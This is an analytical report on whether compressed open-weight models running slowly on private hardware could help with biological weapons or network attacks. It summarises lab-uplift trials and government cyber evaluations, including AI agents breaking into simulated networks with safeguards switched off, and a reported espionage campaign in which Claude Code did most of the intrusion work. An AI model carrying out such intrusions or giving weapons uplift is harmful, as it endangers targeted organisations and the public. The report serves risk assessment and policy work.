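Suppose compression doubles a model's error rate per step from 0.5% to 1%. On a ten-step task, its success rate falls by about five percentage points, which a small benchmark could easily miss. On a 150-step task where errors aren't corrected, its success rate falls by more than half.

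Real agents repair many of their errors, which can hide the damage from compression. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated customer-service cases at 16, 8 and 4 bits. When Gemma-4-31B acted as a telecom company's agent, four-bit compression raised the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool from 19.5% to 38.3%. The four-bit version still completed 65.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% at 16 bits. The benchmark let the agent make ten failed calls before ending the case. When only cases completed with at most two failed calls counted as successes, the four-bit version scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version.

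The original model also made almost all of these errors, but less often. Qwen-3.6 models rarely named unavailable tools at 16 bits and did not do so significantly more often at 4 bits.

Repairs take time as well. At four bits, Gemma made 9.4 calls per case instead of 7.3. If each call takes 500 tokens, the extra calls add half a minute at 35 tokens per second but about 40 minutes at 0.42.

Ordinary benchmarks can therefore be poor predictors of how well a compressed model does agent work. Kim cites a three-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on the AIME, less than a point below the original model, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Dong and colleagues. Four-bit compression lowered their agents' performance by 1 to 3% on workflow planning and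 tool use, but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

Kim's method avoids most of the loss by concentrating on the text the model writes during agent sessions, instead of treating every word in a sample of web pages as equally important. With it, Qwen3.8-27B solved 47 DeepSWE tasks at 3 bits and 46 at 2.5 bits, compared with 44 for the original model. At 2 bits it solved 33. These results cover one model with one attempt per task, so they show that 3-bit agents can work well, but not that most do.

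Which version of a model performs better can also depend on how the versions are tested. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how well two small models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. Depending on the prompt, the four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B scored anywhere from 50 points above the eight-bit version to 35 points below it.

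The evidence for GLM-5.2 itself is less direct. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* describes the four-bit version as "generally lossless", based on how closely its next-token predictions match the original model's. The two-bit version's top prediction matches the original's about 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the one-bit version.

It is hard to judge from those percentages how useful a compressed model is, because it can choose different words from the original and still finish a task. Unsloth found that a heavily compressed Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the original on 77% of single tokens but on only about 8% of 32-token sequences. It advised people to use the one-bit version only for short factual questions, because the model looped and failed to call tools. But in November 2026 it reported that a one-bit version of the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.8% of the DeepSWE tasks.

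### Refusals

Compression could also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, but there is little evidence on this. Jang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found compression can weaken safety-related behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which four-bit models could keep the alignment learned in training. Neither finding is enough to predict how a compressed GLM-5.2 would respond.

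### Smaller models that run fast

According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, Qwen3.8-27B runs on a computer with 17 GB of memory. Kim's 2.5-bit version takes up 8.4 GB and generated 99 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card. Kim's software is slower on other kinds of card, but even a tenth of that speed would be above the slow range.

The smallest models run quickly without a separate graphics card. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured models of 1 to 7 billion parameters at 60 to 127 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro. The same models ran at 15 to 33 tokens per second on a 15-watt circuit board with 8 GB of memory.

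With a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at four bits is often better than a smaller one at 16. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters completed 80.0% of the tasks at four bits and 81.3% at 16. The four-bit version took up about 6.5 GB, less than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and was faster and more accurate than that model.

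Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on an index of test results, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

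More recent scores suggest a similar lag. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from February 2026 scores 144.9. At four bits, a model of that size takes up about 18 GB and fits on an RTX 5090. The Qwen score falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. That puts the lag at roughly 10 to 12 months, but the Qwen score has a margin of error of several points.

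Tuning for benchmarks may explain why small models can disappoint in practice. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running local models at a small software company. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's work covered the price of the company's graphics card within two or three months, but Ellis could not trust the model to work unsupervised. It sometimes got stuck in endless loops or produced false information, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. The benchmark uses problems from public Python projects, whereas Ellis's company writes distributed systems in another language.

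### How far open-weight models trail

Without a limit on size, the lag is shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about four months, with an average gap of 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones. Part of the difference could also come from hosting companies that run open models badly, since testers often use these companies to keep their questions from the developers. The lag on real work could be even longer, because some of the private benchmarks are only partly private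 and none covers everything people use models for.

Keeping up with the frontier can also mean running larger models. Unsloth describes Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as a rival to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models in June 2026. The Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,200 GB at four bits each, and uses 95 billion of them for each token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.1. On the same home computer, the newer Qwen model would need more than twice as much data for each token, and a smaller share of it would fit in memory.

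### A strong model slowly or a weaker one quickly

A private user without expensive hardware has to choose between a strong model that runs slowly and a weaker one that runs fast. In Unsloth's tests on DeepSWE, the original Qwen3.8-27B solved about 40% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.8% even in its one-bit version.

The difference in time is much larger. If each of the 150 tool calls in a task takes 500 tokens, the model has to generate 75,000 tokens. That would take about 42 hours at 0.5 tokens per second, a typical speed for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a MacBook Air, and 13 minutes at the 99 tokens per second that Kim measured for Qwen3.8-27B. Processing input would add time to both, and more to the slower one.

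The faster model could therefore make nearly 200 attempts in the time the stronger one takes to make one. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeded would be 78%. Extra attempts help less in practice, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The user also has to recognise a correct result, which is easy for a program with good tests but much harder for advice on a subject the user doesn't understand. The stronger model is worth the wait for that kind of advice.

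Some users could combine the two by having the weaker model write a draft and the stronger one review it, since a slow machine reads much faster than it writes. At 12 tokens per second for reading and 0.5 for writing, the stronger model would read a 3,000-token draft in about four minutes but need 100 minutes to write one. Any reasoning about the draft would still be generated at the writing speed.

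## Help with biological weapons

Of the proposed ways AI could cause mass harm, help with a biological weapon seems to depend least on fast inference. A spammer needs millions of messages, and a phone fraudster needs each reply within a second or two. But someone trying to make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe by succeeding once, and the laboratory work takes months, so waiting overnight for an answer delays it very little. If this is right, a strong model on a slow private machine would be nearly as dangerous as the same model in a data centre, and controls on fast chips would do little to reduce the danger.

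The argument depends on the model's advice making a large difference. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with AI than they could with other resources, mainly the internet. The argument also depends on the advice keeping most of its value when it comes late or from a weaker model. Several trials have measured uplift with fast hosted models, but nobody appears to have run one with delayed answers.

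### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus but used low-risk materials.

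Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials and equipment.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in keeping cells alive and growing, where Active Site reports success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without. That difference was not quite statistically significant, although it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

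Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 14% could do it with AI, but that share might be as low as 7% or as high as 26%. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

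In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted much higher success rates, with 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group finishing the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it can't show whether there was a modest one.

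AI may have modestly helped people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, left out acquiring materials, simplified some of the work and never asked participants to join the stages together. It was harder in others, because participants had only 156 hours and could not study between sessions. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. The co-author considers it an open question whether such trials understate or overstate the real-life effect.

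### How many tokens the advice took

Novices with AI in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their token totals for the eight weeks ranged from almost zero to 1.4 million.

The table shows the rate needed to produce 23 answers a day. One column gives the rate if all the answers must arrive within the four-hour session, and the other gives the rate if the machine can run around the clock.

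| Length of each answer | Tokens per day | Tokens per second, four-hour session | Tokens per second, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens (a short reply) | 6,900 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 tokens (brief reasoning) | 46,000 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 tokens (long reasoning) | 460,000 | 32 | 5.3 |

Slow hardware can handle all three lengths if the user is willing to wait until the next day, although only the fastest slow machines could finish long reasoning by then. None of them could finish it within the session.

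The answers were probably fairly short, judging by the recorded totals. The heaviest user's 1.4 million tokens come to about 36,000 per session, or 0.42 tokens per second around the clock, which equals Sleeping Robots' best speed with GLM-5.2. Since nobody used more than that, the group must have averaged less than about 1,700 tokens per prompt. However, it is unclear whether the totals include hidden reasoning, and some of the available models, such as OpenAI's o3, reason at length before answering. If they exclude it, the true load could have been several times higher.

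At 0.42 tokens per second, however, a 2,000-token answer takes 79 minutes, so a user would get three answers in a four-hour session instead of 23. Someone who sent 23 prompts in each of the 39 sessions would send about 900. If each prompt depended on the previous answer, the waiting would total 49 days with 2,000-token answers and more than 16 months with 20,000-token ones. A person who knew that answers were slow would presumably ask fewer, more detailed questions, which would reduce the waiting but leave fewer chances to clear up a misunderstanding.

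### Heavier use did not clearly help

If more advice led to more success, the heaviest users should have done best. Hong and colleagues checked this only for the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. Among people with AI, using one standard deviation more tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% range of 0.71 to 2.73 is compatible with a large benefit or none. People also chose how much to use the models, and some may have asked more questions because their work was going badly.

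About 60% of the AI group uploaded images to the models. The number of images they uploaded did not predict success (odds ratio 0.95 per standard deviation). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos show how a skilled person handles the equipment and what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Someone with a slow private model could still watch them, since they are available to anyone with an internet connection.

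Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These findings give only limited support to the argument about slow hardware. They suggest that a novice could use fewer tokens and lose little, but part of the reason is that mid-2025 models gave little help anyway. Every participant also got answers within seconds or minutes, so the trial's light users were not in the same position as someone who has to wait overnight for an answer.

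### Much larger gains on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect on tasks that novices could do entirely on a computer. They gave eight sets of biosecurity-related problems to ten people from outside science and 47 with a background in science and programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI.

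Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. Many novices seem to have failed to get the best answers out of the models or didn't trust the ones they got. This suggests that much of the value was in the model's own answer and that the back-and-forth added little, so a model on slow hardware could still be useful to someone willing to wait for a single good answer. However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

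AI also made no clear difference on one of the long virology problems, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper for that problem. They suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants didn't have to search the literature.

Almost 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, so a malicious user then would have had little reason to use a slow private machine. That may have changed, because developers have since added stronger filters.

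### Why the results at the bench were weaker

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines as skills and intuitions that are difficult to document or teach. Some of it is physical skill that comes with practice. Some is judgement that experts could explain but rarely do, and some is spread across a team whose members know different things. A text model can explain the unwritten judgement if it has learned it, but it can't give anyone the physical skill.

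Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think that people overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, and that carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. They also estimate that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and that working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience.

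The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher. But even with a complete laboratory and eight weeks, no more than 7% of either group finished the core tasks. For most participants, the basic skills a person can pick up in a few weeks were evidently not enough.

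Bad advice was another reason. Researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). One task began with choosing components, which people could do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got that far, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

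In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong components, and another four used the right ones but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. But even with better advice, some of the 31 people might still have failed at the lab work. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet group made the same mistakes.

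Novices are also poor at noticing when an answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that would lose one question on a computer test can waste several days in a laboratory and spoil every later step.

Small differences in skill or advice also compound over many stages, as small errors do in agent work. Someone with a 70% chance of getting through each of six stages will complete all six about 12% of the time, compared with 26% for someone with an 80% chance at each stage. AI could double the final success rate by helping a little at every stage, and a trial in which only nine people finished would probably be too small to detect the effect.

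Automation may make it easier to go from biology work on a computer to physical work in a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduces a set of computer-based biology tasks on which leading AI agents match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and the robot completed a piece of routine DNA work. A robot can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but only if they have access to one, and one supervised success doesn't show that it would work reliably.

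### What newer models and expert trials add

The participants in the Active Site trial used models that are now more than a year old. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the open-weight models of late 2026 are probably stronger than any the participants used. The trial therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much help a model running on a private machine could now give.

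Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1, the version on general release, has extra safeguards in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the previous version could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

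The trials behind such judgements mostly test planning on paper. In Anthropic's 33-participant trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model earned 64% of the available points, and those with only the internet earned 37%. No plan was fully viable. In a 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4.5, experts with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virology planning task as experts with only the internet.

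These gains are larger than those from earlier models. In 2024, RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without AI, and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found small improvements that were also not significant. The comparison is loose because the studies also differed in their tasks, scoring and participants.

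EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also found weaknesses in AI models, which had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to carry out a genetic design task from start to finish. The article appeared a week after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

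Nobody appears to have published a bench trial with 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's. The co-author who wrote for METR would like to see one every six months, but considers experienced staff harder to find than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million. That schedule depends on the developer being able to tighten a hosted model's safeguards if a trial turns out badly. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

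### Novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about whether uplift to novices or to trained people matters more. The case for worrying about novices is that there are vastly more of them. If AI could give them a specialist's abilities, it would remove the main obstacle now stopping most of those who might want to cause harm. The case for worrying about trained people is that they are much closer to success, so less help could be enough.

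The expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance:

expected successes = people who try × chance of success

If a thousand less skilled people each had a 0.1% chance of carrying out a biological attack, and twenty more skilled people each had a 5% chance, the expected number of attacks from each group would be one. Doubling either group's chances would therefore add the same danger. Much of the disagreement is about how many people at each level of skill would ever try, which nobody knows.

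Some evidence suggests that trained people benefit more from AI. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by only 0.25, although neither result was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more because they can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and fit good ones into existing work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points to experts in neighbouring disciplines, who could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have laboratory skills, so we can infer little about how they would perform from the weak results for novices in the laboratory.

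Recent cases also support this. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that worried Anthropic. But these cases are weak evidence about who is most dangerous, because scientists ask far more technical questions than other people, so they are more likely to trigger a filter, and a worrying line of research can have a legitimate purpose.

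Trained people may have less to gain from a model than novices do, since they already know much of what it could provide and can ask colleagues about the rest. Novices also vary widely in ability. In the Active Site trial, each standard deviation increase in score on a non-verbal reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at the cell task. Small differences in previous biology experience had no measurable effect. The average result for novices may therefore be a poor guide to how the few who are unusually able and persistent would do.

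A bench trial with experts would help settle the matter, but none on the scale of Active Site's seems to exist. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. In a discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to the Active Site trial, one concern was that experts differ too much to provide a clear baseline. A commenter replied that with about 100 experts, random assignment should even out the differences.

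Slow hardware handicaps novices more than trained people. Novices need help often, even with problems a trained person would solve alone, and they can't tell which answers need a follow-up question. A trained person might have only a few hard questions in a week. Five answers of 20,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, or 0.17 tokens per second over the week, which even the slowest machines in the slow range can manage.

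### Would late or weaker answers still help?

Sceptics of the slow-hardware argument can object that much of a model's value in a laboratory comes from timely answers. Cells keep growing or dying while the user waits. If an answer takes all night and the model has misunderstood the question, the user has lost a day, and beginners often ask unclear questions. The clearest benefit in the Active Site trial was that people with AI needed fewer attempts at the cell task and succeeded about six days sooner. Some of that gain may have come from quick answers to problems as they arose.

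However, the help that people valued most usually did not need to be fast. Among the participants with AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 35% rated explaining concepts as the most useful kind of help, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose detecting errors. These opinions may be a poor guide to what improved their work, because major corrections of errors became much more common with AI, while independent research and explanation did not clearly change. Corrections lose more value from delay than explanations or information do, at least when they concern lab work already under way.

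Less accurate answers may be a more serious problem than slow ones. Compressing smaller models does the most damage to facts they already recalled poorly, and specialised laboratory knowledge probably includes many such facts. The mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found came from full hosted models and were enough to mislead dozens of people. A heavily compressed copy would probably make more mistakes, and a novice would be unlikely to notice them.

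That obstacle shrinks as open-weight models improve. A Qwen model small enough to run fast on one graphics card already scores close to o3, one of the main models in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. It may still know much less biology than o3, because small models can store fewer facts. But users may no longer have to wait for answers comparable to those of mid-2025.

Slow hardware would probably remove little of the help that trained people get, since they have fewer questions and can check the answers. It could remove a lot of the help that novices get, although fast models gave them only modest help in 2025. A trial could measure the loss by giving one group immediate answers and making another wait until the next session for answers from the same model.

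## Finding software flaws and attacking networks

An attack on a computer system needs no laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work itself. It can read code, write programs, run them and see at once whether they worked. Whether slow hardware is enough depends on where the work takes place.

Attackers need only a copy of a program to search its code for flaws offline. Nobody else can see the search, and it can run for months. A flaw stays useful until someone else finds it and users install a patch. An intruder in a company's network may have only hours, because staff or automatic systems may notice activity on the company's machines and respond.

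### AISI's tests of open-weight models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on both kinds of work in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large Chinese model. Part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, which are self-contained problems in areas such as cryptography and vulnerability research. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks required only a general technical background, and eight required at least ten years' experience.

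GLM-5.2 did about as well at all levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the technical skill or has failed to sustain a long plan.

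Based on the combined tests, AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models.

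The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. It contained deliberate weaknesses, the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The test therefore measures whether a model can get through a weak network, but provides little evidence of whether it could do so before someone stopped it.

### The follow-up on Kimi K3

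AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

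The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports similar findings. Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack on track and recovering from setbacks. On harder problems that required original research into flaws, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

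### From token budgets to waiting times

GLM-5.2's best speed on Sleeping Robots' workstation was 0.42 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 2.5 million tokens would take 69 days, and writing 100 million would take 7.5 years.

Those figures are far too high, because most of the tokens in AISI's budgets are not written by the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the limits cover input, output and reasoning together, so everything an agent rereads counts again at each step. If each step adds s tokens to the record, the count after n steps is:

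tokens counted = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

With 1,000 new tokens per step, an agent uses up a budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 70 steps. Only 70,000 of those tokens (2.8%) are new text, and some of that text comes from tools. With 10,000 new tokens per step, the budget lasts about 22 steps, and about 9% of it is new text. On longer runs, AISI's software replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the record doesn't grow indefinitely.

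AISI has not published the split between input and output, but the cost of a run puts a limit on it. Anthropic's list prices for both Opus models were $25 per million output tokens, $5 for new input and $0.50 for input already in the cache. If W is the number of tokens written, in millions, and everything else came from the cache, then:

25 × W + 0.50 × (100 − W) = 85

This gives W = 1.4. Any new input would have cost more and left less money for output, so the Opus models wrote at most about 1.4% of their 100 million tokens. A home machine that keeps its cache doesn't have to process the rest again.

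The same calculation is less precise for GLM-5.2. At $4.40 per million output tokens, the highest hosted price in the range, $46 would buy 10.5 million tokens if the input were free. Output tokens were therefore at most about a tenth of the total, and probably much less.

The table shows how long the writing would take at 0.42 tokens per second. AISI has used the 50-million-token budget in other tests of narrow tasks.

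| Token budget | If the model writes all of it | If it writes 10% | If it writes 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 69 days | 7 days | 23 hours |
| 50 million | 3.8 years | 4.5 months | 19 days |
| 100 million | 7.5 years | 9 months | 39 days |

The right share is less certain for the narrow tasks because short runs involve less rereading. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, which were probably among the easier ones, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task. That would buy at most about 600,000 output tokens, which would take up to 17 days to generate at 0.42 tokens per second.

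Reading new input also takes time. The $85 run included at most about 8 million tokens of new input. Reading that much would take about a week at the 12 tokens per second Li measured on a MacBook Air, and almost a year at the 0.25 tokens per second of Suram's desktop. Each tool result also adds a fixed delay. Even a 22-token prompt took 65 seconds on Li's machine, so a thousand tool results would add 18 hours.

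With those allowances, a full run on The Last Ones would take one to several months on the workstation. That is still very slow, but someone might wait that long. At 6 tokens per second, the top of the slow range, writing 1.4 million tokens would take less than three days.

GLM-5.2 is not capable enough to finish the attack, even with more time. Kimi K3 can finish it occasionally, but its fastest reported speed on home hardware is 0.11 tokens per second. At that speed, a run of 1.4 million tokens would take about 147 days. With one success in ten runs, a user would expect to wait up to four years, assuming that Kimi K3 writes no more than Opus does and that compression does not make it less capable.

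### How soon defenders respond

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a model writes 1.4% of the tokens in its budget, it would write about 420,000 in the shortest successful runs and 1.4 million in a run that uses the full 100 million. In a real intrusion, how fast it must write them depends on how long the attacker goes unnoticed, which the attacker can't know in advance.

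| Time before defenders respond | Rate for a 30-million-token run | Rate for a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 117 tokens per second | 389 tokens per second |
| 1 day | 4.9 tokens per second | 16 tokens per second |
| 1 week | 0.7 tokens per second | 2.3 tokens per second |
| 30 days | 0.16 tokens per second | 0.54 tokens per second |

Slow hardware is almost useless to an attacker if defenders respond within a day, but the better slow machines are fast enough if defenders take a week. More machines would let an attacker try several networks at once, but they would not help much with a single network, because what the model does next depends on what it has just found.

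Fast hosted models can already break into a well-defended simulated network within a day. AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no way in that was left deliberately. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

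At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, $168 buys at most 4.2 million tokens. An equally capable model on private hardware would take up to eight days to generate that many at 6 tokens per second, and nearly four months at 0.42 tokens per second.

Zero Energy had no defenders either. In a response quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the latest models could perhaps break into some British company networks, especially those with weak security, but it expects that defenders could usually detect the attack. AISI's result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

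There is little public evidence on how much an active defender changes the outcome. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that automated attackers succeeded in 0 to 55% of cases once an automated defender began changing the network's settings during the attack, but the company sells security software and so has an interest in the result. Still, a defender who can change the network within seconds is a particular problem for a slow attacker. At 0.42 tokens per second, a model needs 40 minutes to write a 1,000-token step, and the network may have changed by then.

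Many real networks have no one monitoring them, so an intruder can go unnoticed for a long time. A live attack therefore needs a fast model only when the target organisation monitors its systems and acts on the alarms. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it plans to add active defences to its tests, which would make it possible to measure how much speed matters.

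### Reported AI-assisted intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

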